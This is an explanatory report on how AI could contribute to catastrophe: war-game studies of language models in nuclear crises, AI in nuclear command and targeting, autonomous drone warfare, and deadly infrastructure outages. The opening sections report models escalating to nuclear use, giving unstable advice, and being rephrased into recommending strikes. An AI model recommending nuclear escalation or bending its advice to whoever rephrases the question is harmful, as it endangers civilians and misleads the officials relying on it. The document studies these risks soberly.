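A leader who has the facts right could still get bad advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

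On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither side could see the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Twelve of the games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

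In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack, which would strike the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Games in which it crossed the tactical threshold | Games in which it reached strategic threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
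|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading unless you account for accidents. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most between types of game. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadline games also involved different crises, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

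The game's rules explain part of these results. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, so restraint was usually a losing strategy. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. The 95% figure counts every action at or above the tactical level on Payne's scale, including some that are threats, so the share of games in which a model used a nuclear weapon could be lower.

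*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models were far less willing to use nuclear weapons when asked for a single recommendation. The study gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in which real nuclear powers were the decision-makers. The models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

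The recommendations were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Countries have different nuclear doctrines, which a good adviser would take into account, so this difference isn't necessarily bias.

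A model's advice on whether to launch a nuclear strike can depend on the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it recommended one in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When only a launch could prevent defeat, the language made little difference to its advice.

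In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries more associations with the human cost of nuclear weapons, though the experiment can't confirm this explanation. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs, whatever the language.

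### What a game can show about real advice

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Open-ended games | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Crossed it in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, five options | Under 2% of answers |
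| Touchent | Last round, no possible retaliation, in English | 100% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because each game contains many decisions. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at some point in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly that length. Most of the rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and instructions. A model that is told to win and given a move that guarantees victory with no downside may just be playing the game well. Touchent used a board game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

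We therefore can't infer from these results how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. A model in that role would have information about allies, secret talks and the people living in the target cities, and the president would also hear from human advisers. None of the three experiments included human players for comparison. The models tested are also older than those governments could use now.

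The experiments give good reason to doubt that models have an aversion to nuclear weapons that would hold in any situation. A small change to the question, or simply asking it again, can change the answer. In a real crisis, an official who favours a strike could keep rephrasing the question until the model agrees, then present the answer as independent analysis.

### Less time to decide

AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. If it cuts the time needed to assess a warning from five minutes to one, a leader gains four minutes to think, call the other side or wait for more radar data. But governments may instead use the faster assessment to act sooner, especially if they expect their rivals to do the same.

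The Irregular Warfare Center points to Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which are already shortening the time between detecting a launch and having to respond. The less time there is, the harder it is for humans to check an AI system's assessment. A president with 30 seconds to review one would formally remain in charge but could do little more than accept or reject it as a whole.

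Payne's deadline games offer only indirect evidence about time pressure, because the deadline was a final turn after which a loss would become permanent, not a limit on how long the models had to think. Some models took a nuclear gamble when the alternative was certain defeat. Real leaders could face a similar choice if they believed they were about to lose their weapons.

### Finding hidden weapons

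Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Countries protect that ability by hiding some of their weapons, usually on submarines or trucks. AI could help an enemy find these weapons by searching satellite images, radio signals and underwater recordings much faster than human analysts. If a government believed it could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, it might be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

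A successful first strike would still be extremely difficult. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten would survive. If the chance were 99%, one would survive on average, and the attacker would have a 37% chance of destroying them all. The 37% figure assumes that the chances are independent, but one leak could expose every launcher, and one good trick could hide them all. A single surviving missile could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and the attacker would also have to deal with submarines. The defender can also use AI to design decoys and plan less predictable movements.

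A more plausible danger is that a government fears a first strike that its rival can't carry out. It may then keep its missiles on higher alert, let lower-ranking commanders fire them, or launch early in a crisis so as not to lose them. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn in one of Payne's scenarios, where both sides feared a first strike. The Arms Control Association adds that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear facilities during a conventional war and provoke a nuclear response. This could happen even if the attacker didn't intend to threaten the other side's deterrent.

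### How much AI is in nuclear systems, and what governments have promised

No government has announced that an AI system can order a nuclear launch. American warning systems have long been partly automatic, but Agahi notes that human operators still interpret the signals and assess the threat. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to use AI to combine information from satellites, radar and intelligence. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks.

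Experts disagree about how fast AI is moving into nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp think nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Arms Control Association describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a nuclear system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* counts intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which could affect how leaders interpret a warning. By that definition, AI is already involved, since militaries have used it for such work in conventional wars.

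Governments have made promises about only the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, though they think much work remains. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some kind of commitment to human control.

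The United States and China reached a second understanding in November 2026, which was broader but vaguer. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

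These promises are useful because they make it harder for a government to justify an automatic launch system, but they would be very difficult to verify. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software a command centre runs or how carefully an officer reads its output. The Arms Control Association proposes a binding agreement on human control and technical barriers that would stop AI systems from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. It also wants countries to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would help even if every AI system worked perfectly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends regular independent reviews of how nuclear systems could fail, with AI included.

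### Why a human decision may not be enough

AI could lead to nuclear war even if a human makes the final decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that this could happen with current systems, without superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). An AI system could overwhelm leaders with information, some of it false or lacking context, at a moment when they already struggle to grasp what nuclear war would mean. It could do this without ever recommending a strike.

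Slovic and Lin support the argument with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a winnable ground war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would end the fighting sooner and save American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it. In a separate group, where it would kill 2 million, 27.6% did. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing", meaning that beyond a certain point, more deaths no longer feel much worse.

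When the participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%. But total support for using nuclear weapons rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. An AI system that drafts a list of options for a leader could have the same effect by including an extreme option, even if every fact on the list were correct.

The survey is good evidence of a human weakness but weaker evidence that AI would make it worse. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences, while presidents have advisers and know that an enemy may retaliate. Human staff also drew up misleading lists of options long before AI. Slovic and Lin argue that AI adds danger mostly through the speed and volume of its output, which the experiment did not test. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* concludes that AI will not start a nuclear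 war anytime soon, though its title points to the same human weakness that worries Slovic and Lin.

### How many people would die

AI would affect the chance of a nuclear war much more than the number of people killed in one. The death toll would depend mainly on how many weapons hit cities, and then on whether smoke from the fires ruined harvests around the world.

In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between the United States and Russia and estimated that it would kill 34 million people and injure 57 million within hours. They left out later deaths from radiation and hunger. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues estimated both immediate deaths and deaths from famine. Three of their cases show the range of their estimates.

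| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Immediate deaths | People without enough food to survive after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

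The largest war would immediately kill about 4% of the people now alive, well below the 10% that defines a global catastrophe. Whether nuclear war would be a global catastrophe therefore depends largely on the famine. Some people would survive even the worst case, and researchers at RAND doubt that nuclear weapons could kill everyone.

The famine estimates depend on a theory called nuclear winter. Burning cities would produce soot, and the heat of the largest fires would carry some of it into the stratosphere, above the clouds. Rain could not wash it out there, so it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Temperatures would fall and crops would fail, even in countries far from the war.

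Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, with little lasting effect on the climate. Robock and colleagues, who support the nuclear winter theory, replied that the modelled area had too little to burn, unlike a dense South Asian city. In 2020, Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the result depends on the amount of fuel. In their simulations, dense fuel sent soot into the stratosphere and dimmed sunlight for about four years, while the soot from sparse fuel soon washed out.

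Real fires give mixed evidence about how high smoke from burning cities would rise. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells stayed low in 1991, contrary to some scientists' predictions. Smoke from Australia's wildfires in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and lifted it higher, as the theory predicts. Neither closely resembles a burning city, and a modern city of concrete and steel may burn differently from Hiroshima, which was largely wooden.

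The number of deaths would also depend on what survivors did. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop, and they did not assume that farmers would switch to hardier crops or that people would eat unusual foods such as seaweed. Good planning could save a great many people. But the study did not fully account for shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make farming harder even where the weather allowed it.

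## Automated weapons and wars that outrun their commanders

Wars can kill tens of millions of people without AI or nuclear weapons. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, about 3% of those then alive, and the two atomic bombs accounted for only a few hundred thousand of those deaths. AI could raise the toll of a future war by making killing so cheap and easy to organise that a government or small group no longer needs many willing soldiers. It could also let automated forces on both sides respond to each other's attacks too quickly for their leaders to stop the fighting.

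An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Navies have used simple versions, such as automatic guns against incoming missiles, for years. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems able to attack targets without a human operator. It is less certain that such weapons have attacked people. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish-made drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own, but the report's wording left room for doubt.

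### Killing with fewer people

Mass killing has usually required many participants. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed at least half a million. But participants can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet officers declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed. An autonomous weapon would attack unless its designers had programmed it not to, so a government could use it against its own people even if its soldiers refused. Maas and colleagues name repression and genocide as possibilities that deserve more research.

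Rwanda also supports the opposite argument, since its government found plenty of willing killers and armed many of them with machetes. Autonomous weapons would matter most to a government that has money and factories but few loyal soldiers.

The first-person-view drones used in Ukraine, which pilots steer into their targets by video, now cost only about $500 each. Most still need a pilot for each flight. If each pilot could carry out ten attacks a day, two million attacks in a month would take about 6,700 pilots. Full autonomy would remove the need for nearly all of these pilots, but people would still have to load, transport and launch the drones.

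### What a million deaths would require

Ukrainian officials say their country produced roughly 4 million drones in 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that Russia suffered about 415,000 casualties that year, and its figures for the whole war imply that about 27% of casualties were deaths. If drones caused 70% of the deaths, a share commonly quoted for casualties as a whole, they killed about 78,000 Russian soldiers that year, or about one for every 50 drones produced.

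This ratio is crude because some of the drones were for surveillance and others never left storage. The soldiers were also dispersed, dug in and protected by jammers, so unprepared civilians would be much easier to kill. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose estimate Maas and colleagues discuss, assumed that half of all attacks would succeed, or two drones per casualty. The table uses the higher Ukrainian price instead of the $100 per drone he assumed.

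| Assumption | Drones per death | Drones for a million deaths | Cost at $500 each | Time at Ukraine's 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's success rate | 2 | 2 million | $1 billion | 6 months |
| An intermediate case | 10 | 10 million | $5 billion | 2.5 years |
| The rate in Ukraine | 50 | 50 million | $25 billion | 12.5 years |

A large country could afford any of these. Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones in the near future, partly because a 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases over the following decade at only about 80,000 military surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones. Ukraine now makes about that many drones in a week, although most are much smaller, so limited production is now a much weaker reason for doubt.

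Delivery is still a serious obstacle. Small attack drones typically fly 10 to 20 kilometres, so someone has to bring them close to their victims. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled in on trucks, an operation it said took 18 months to prepare. At 200 drones per truck, two million would fill 10,000 trucks. An army surrounding a city could assemble such a fleet, but a terrorist group could hardly do so unnoticed.

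Defenders have nets, guns, jammers and interceptor drones, though jamming works less well against autonomous drones because they don't need a radio link to a pilot. Solid walls largely protect people from small explosive charges, and most survivors of the first wave would stay indoors. An attacker would also need millions of motors and batteries. Many of these come from China, so a Chinese export ban could stop most other countries from building a fleet quickly.

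A group with a few thousand drones might still kill thousands of people in a crowded place. Maas and colleagues also consider terrorists using drones to spread a chemical or biological agent, or to attack nuclear power plants. In those cases the death toll would depend mostly on the agent or the plant.

Drones alone are very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Even at two drones per death, killing 800 million people would take 1.6 billion drones, or 400 years of Ukraine's 2025 output. Production could grow enormously, but people would have years to notice and respond.

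### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, argues that large swarms of armed, autonomous drones should count as weapons of mass destruction. In a passage that Maas and colleagues quote, he concedes that swarms are unlikely to match most nuclear weapons, but thinks they could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Supporters of this view add that no human could supervise so many drones individually, and that one software error could affect all of them.

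The main objection is that a swarm is a large number of small conventional weapons. Its harm grows with the number of drones, and a commander may be able to call it off. It could also attack tanks while sparing the people nearby, which a nuclear weapon used on a city can't do.

A 1948 UN definition of weapons of mass destruction covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus future weapons with comparable destructive effects. A million drones programmed to kill everyone in a city would seem to qualify, while a hundred programmed to attack tanks would not. This makes the label awkward for arms control, because inspectors could find the same type of drone in both cases. The label would still be useful if it made governments more reluctant to build or sell very large swarms.

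### The war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the clearest case so far of AI speeding up attacks. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined data from satellites, drones and other sources to recommend targets. It supported almost all the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

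People chose whether to act on Maven's recommendations, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But it greatly reduced the work involved. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said processes that once took hours or days now took seconds because of AI. The same speed could save lives. The Washington Institute cites an Air Force commander who said threat warnings now reached aircrews in two or three seconds, rather than 20 or 30 minutes.

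More targets did not bring a decisive victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the fighting went on (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. If he is right, AI could make wars deadlier by making it easy to keep bombing without a plan to end the fighting.

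### The school in Minab

On the first day, missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said the attack killed more than 150 people, including about 120 schoolchildren. There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate. A preliminary American military inquiry also found US forces likely responsible. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Cooper told Congress the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

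The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what we know about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. American databases listed the compound as a military site, although a wall appears to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

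A UN fact-finding mission reported another possible cause, that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Both explanations could be true. The mission found no evidence that the school had a military use and concluded that the attack was indiscriminate and reckless, and therefore a war crime.

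The role of AI is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated records. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed human error. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, so using outdated data would be a preventable configuration failure.

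Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven at the time, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that humans make the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has since said that the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

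Old data could have caused the same mistake without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner without using AI, killing 290 people. In Minab, however, speed and staff cuts left fewer chances to catch the error. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch. One reviewer working without a break would have had less than 86 seconds for each of the first day's targets. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures even when it did not create the faulty intelligence.

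### Does precision reduce civilian deaths?

Precise weapons can greatly reduce civilian deaths when the alternative is bombing a whole area. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, mostly by burning residential districts. A guided missile can destroy one building and leave the rest of the street standing.

But precision doesn't help if someone chooses the wrong building. It can also encourage an army to attack more often. If AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but the army carries out five times as many strikes, it will make two and a half times as many mistakes.

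Israel's war in Gaza raised the same concern on a larger scale. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* cited Israeli intelligence officers who said an AI system called Lavender had identified up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said about 10% of its identifications were wrong and that officers often spent only 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

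Precise weapons reduce accidental harm only when the people using them are trying to avoid it, and they also help people who want to kill civilians. In and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, Russian drone pilots attacked civilians they could see on camera. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that these attacks were crimes against humanity.

AI could still make war less deadly for civilians if armies used it to look for reasons not to strike. After Minab, Palantir added tools that search for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features. He thinks checking the results of strikes afterwards is more important than settling whether a human or a machine made the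 decision. Without those checks, an army can't know whether its tools are reducing mistakes.

### Automated red lines

People still approved the strikes in Iran, but Critch and Tsimerman imagine a future war in which no person does. In their story, countries automate their mines, farms and factories, trade less with one another and prepare more for war. They station millions of drones along their borders, at first under human command. As the fleets grow, AI systems take over nearly all control because only they can coordinate so many machines.

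Governments then write "red lines" into the software, so that a fleet attacks automatically if an enemy crosses one. Leaders tighten these rules to look tough in negotiations. The rules are narrow at first, but the counterattacks are excessive, so each response crosses another of the enemy's red lines and triggers a larger response. Leaders who want to end the fighting find it hard to do so and look weak at home. The war spreads around the world and kills almost everyone, while the machines continue to fight.

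Whether such a conflict grows depends largely on how big each response is compared with the attack before it. If each response is 1.5 times as large, the tenth is about 58 times the size of the first attack, but if each is 0.8 times as large, the tenth is about 11% of that size. Ten responses at ten minutes each take 100 minutes, which might be too little time for leaders to work out who started the fighting.

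Something similar has already happened in financial markets. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. American regulators found that an investment firm's program had started selling 75,000 futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. Other programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Researchers dispute how much that program contributed to the crash, and prosecutors later charged a British trader whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure.

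Every program could follow its rules correctly and still contribute to a result that hardly anyone wanted, much as in the story of the red lines. But an exchange could stop all the traders at once. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped prices recover, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Enemies at war have no equivalent body that can stop both sides, and deaths can't be reversed.

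A war would also move more slowly than a market. Drones need time to fly, and they run out of batteries and ammunition. Governments can require human approval for large counterattacks even if they automate defence against incoming missiles. The scenario therefore depends on leaders giving up nearly all control and on factories continuing to supply the machines as people die. There would also have to be a reason why drones built to defend borders would kill civilians everywhere.

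Some evidence supports the early steps. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, partly because the batteries' automatic systems misclassified the aircraft. In a 2020 war game by RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Neither case involved two automated armies in a real war. A border clash that grows into a major war within hours is much more plausible than one that kills almost everyone, though such a war could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

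### Where the rules stand

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, but the laws of war still apply to them. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Governments have discussed further rules since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but that forum works by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling for more talks, by 166 votes to 3.

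The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, with limits on the rest. Supporters can point to blinding laser weapons, which governments banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. Sceptics reply that a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, so this ban would be much harder to verify than the one on lasers.

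Promises of human control need to be specific. American policy, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve every attack. The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi is vaguer. To prevent runaway escalation, rivals could also agree that automatic counterattacks may target only the weapons attacking them, and that any strike across a border must wait for a delay and a call between commanders.

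## The loss of power, water and other essential services

A blackout can kill people. Nearly every service in a modern city needs electricity, and most now also need working computers, so one failure can spread to other services. AI could contribute by helping someone attack those computers, by making mistakes while running them, or by giving many services the same weak point.

### How an outage becomes deadly

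A power cut puts some people in danger within hours. In the United States, about 3 million people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, use medical equipment at home that needs electricity, such as ventilators and oxygen machines. Others die in fires started by candles, or from carbon monoxide after running a generator indoors.

The water supply usually fails next. Electric pumps keep the pipes under pressure, and the water stored in towers may last only a day or so. Once the pressure drops, dirty groundwater can leak into the pipes. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries, and dialysis and sterilisation need clean water. Most gas boilers stop as well, because their fans, pumps and controls run on electricity.

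During a power cut, card payments, cash machines and petrol pumps stop working. Food in a closed fridge stays safe for only about four hours, and supermarkets rely on deliveries every few days, so an outage that lasts a week over a large area can cause a food shortage. Repairs also slow down, because the crews need fuel and phones.

The death toll can rise faster than the length of the outage. A family with three days of food and water can sit out a one-day blackout but may be in serious trouble after ten days. The size of the area also matters because help comes from outside it. When one city loses power, its neighbours can send generators and take in patients, but in a nationwide blackout they need the generators themselves.

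### What past outages have cost

In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze power stations and gas equipment. Power cuts then stopped more of the gas equipment, which left power stations short of fuel and made the blackout worse. A University of Houston survey found that 69% of adults in the area served by the state's main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and 49% lost running water. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, nearly two-thirds of them from cold. BuzzFeed News estimated that the storm killed about 700 people, by comparing all deaths in the period with the number normally expected. The grid's operator later said the whole system had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have taken weeks to reverse.

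Hurricane Maria cut off power to all of Puerto Rico's 3.3 million people in September 2017, and the last customers waited nearly 11 months to get it back. The government at first counted 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018. A Harvard-led survey found that households went without electricity for an average of 84 days in 2017 alone. Respondents blamed about a third of the deaths in their households on delayed or interrupted medical care.

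The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 affected far more people but killed far fewer. Rising voltage made power plants disconnect one after another, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Most people had power again in about ten hours. Press reports linked about eight deaths to the outage, including a family poisoned by generator fumes and people whose breathing equipment stopped.

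Computers can also fail without a power cut. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and researchers at the University of California, San Diego detected disruption at about a third of the more than 2,200 American hospitals they examined. No deaths have been confirmed, though they would be hard to detect. Ransomware attacks on American hospitals, in which criminals lock the computers and demand payment, killed an estimated 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, according to one study.

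The table also includes the 2003 North American blackout, but only for New York City, where Anderson and Bell estimated 90 excess deaths. The last column gives deaths per person-day, which is one person without power for one day.

| Event | People without power | Typical duration | Deaths | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | About 18 million | 42 hours | 246 counted, about 700 excess | 8 to 22 |
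| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | 84 days or more | 2,975 excess | At most 11 |
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | About a day | 90 excess | 11 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 55 million | 10 hours | About 8 counted | 0.3 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None (8.5 million computers crashed) | Hours to days | None confirmed | Not applicable |

These rates are crude. Maria also wrecked homes and roads, and some of the deaths in Texas were road accidents on ice. The low Iberian figure partly reflects a mild spring day, and it includes only deaths that someone connected to the blackout, so it would miss most heart attacks the blackout caused. Still, the rates for three very different disasters are roughly ten deaths per million person-days, which gives a starting point for thinking about a larger disaster.

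### Would a year without power kill most Americans?

People who warn about attacks on the grid often say that a year-long national blackout would kill up to 90% of Americans. The figure goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electrical equipment. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a then-unpublished novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which most Americans die after such an attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission on the subject, said the figure was in the right range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

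Other advocates then repeated the number to Congress, and it came to sound like a research finding, though Graham had offered only a rough comparison with the past. The comparison leaves out repairs, rationing, foreign aid and people moving to places with food, all of which could reduce deaths. It is also too optimistic in some ways, because most Americans now lack the horses, wells and nearby farms that rural Americans had in the nineteenth century.

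Past outages suggest a much lower figure, at least as a starting point. At 11 deaths per million person-days, a year without power for 340 million people would cause about 1.4 million deaths, or 0.4% of the population. Killing 90% would take a rate more than 200 times as high. The rate would surely rise as stored food, fuel and medicine ran out, and Puerto Rico had help from a rich country. The toll would therefore probably be higher than 1.4 million, but nobody has good evidence for how much higher.

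The blackout itself is the less likely part of the claim. A grid stays down for a year only if much of its equipment is broken. In Puerto Rico the storm had torn down the poles and wires, whereas Spain and Portugal restored their grid about 16 hours after a total blackout because almost nothing was damaged. Computer attacks can break equipment. In 2007, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator in a demonstration by sending commands to its circuit breakers. Large transformers are the biggest worry because a replacement can take more than a year to arrive, but an attacker would have to destroy a great many of them to keep a grid down for a year.

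Even if the 90% figure were right, the roughly 306 million deaths would be less than 4% of humanity. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but well short of a global catastrophe unless the loss of American food exports and trade killed hundreds of millions of people elsewhere.

### Attacks, errors and shared suppliers

The best-known attack on a power grid took place in Ukraine in December 2015. Hackers whom American officials later tied to Russian military intelligence spent months inside the networks of three electricity companies, then remotely opened circuit breakers and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Much of their work was studying the networks and learning how each company's equipment operated. AI could speed up that kind of work and let a less skilled group attempt it.

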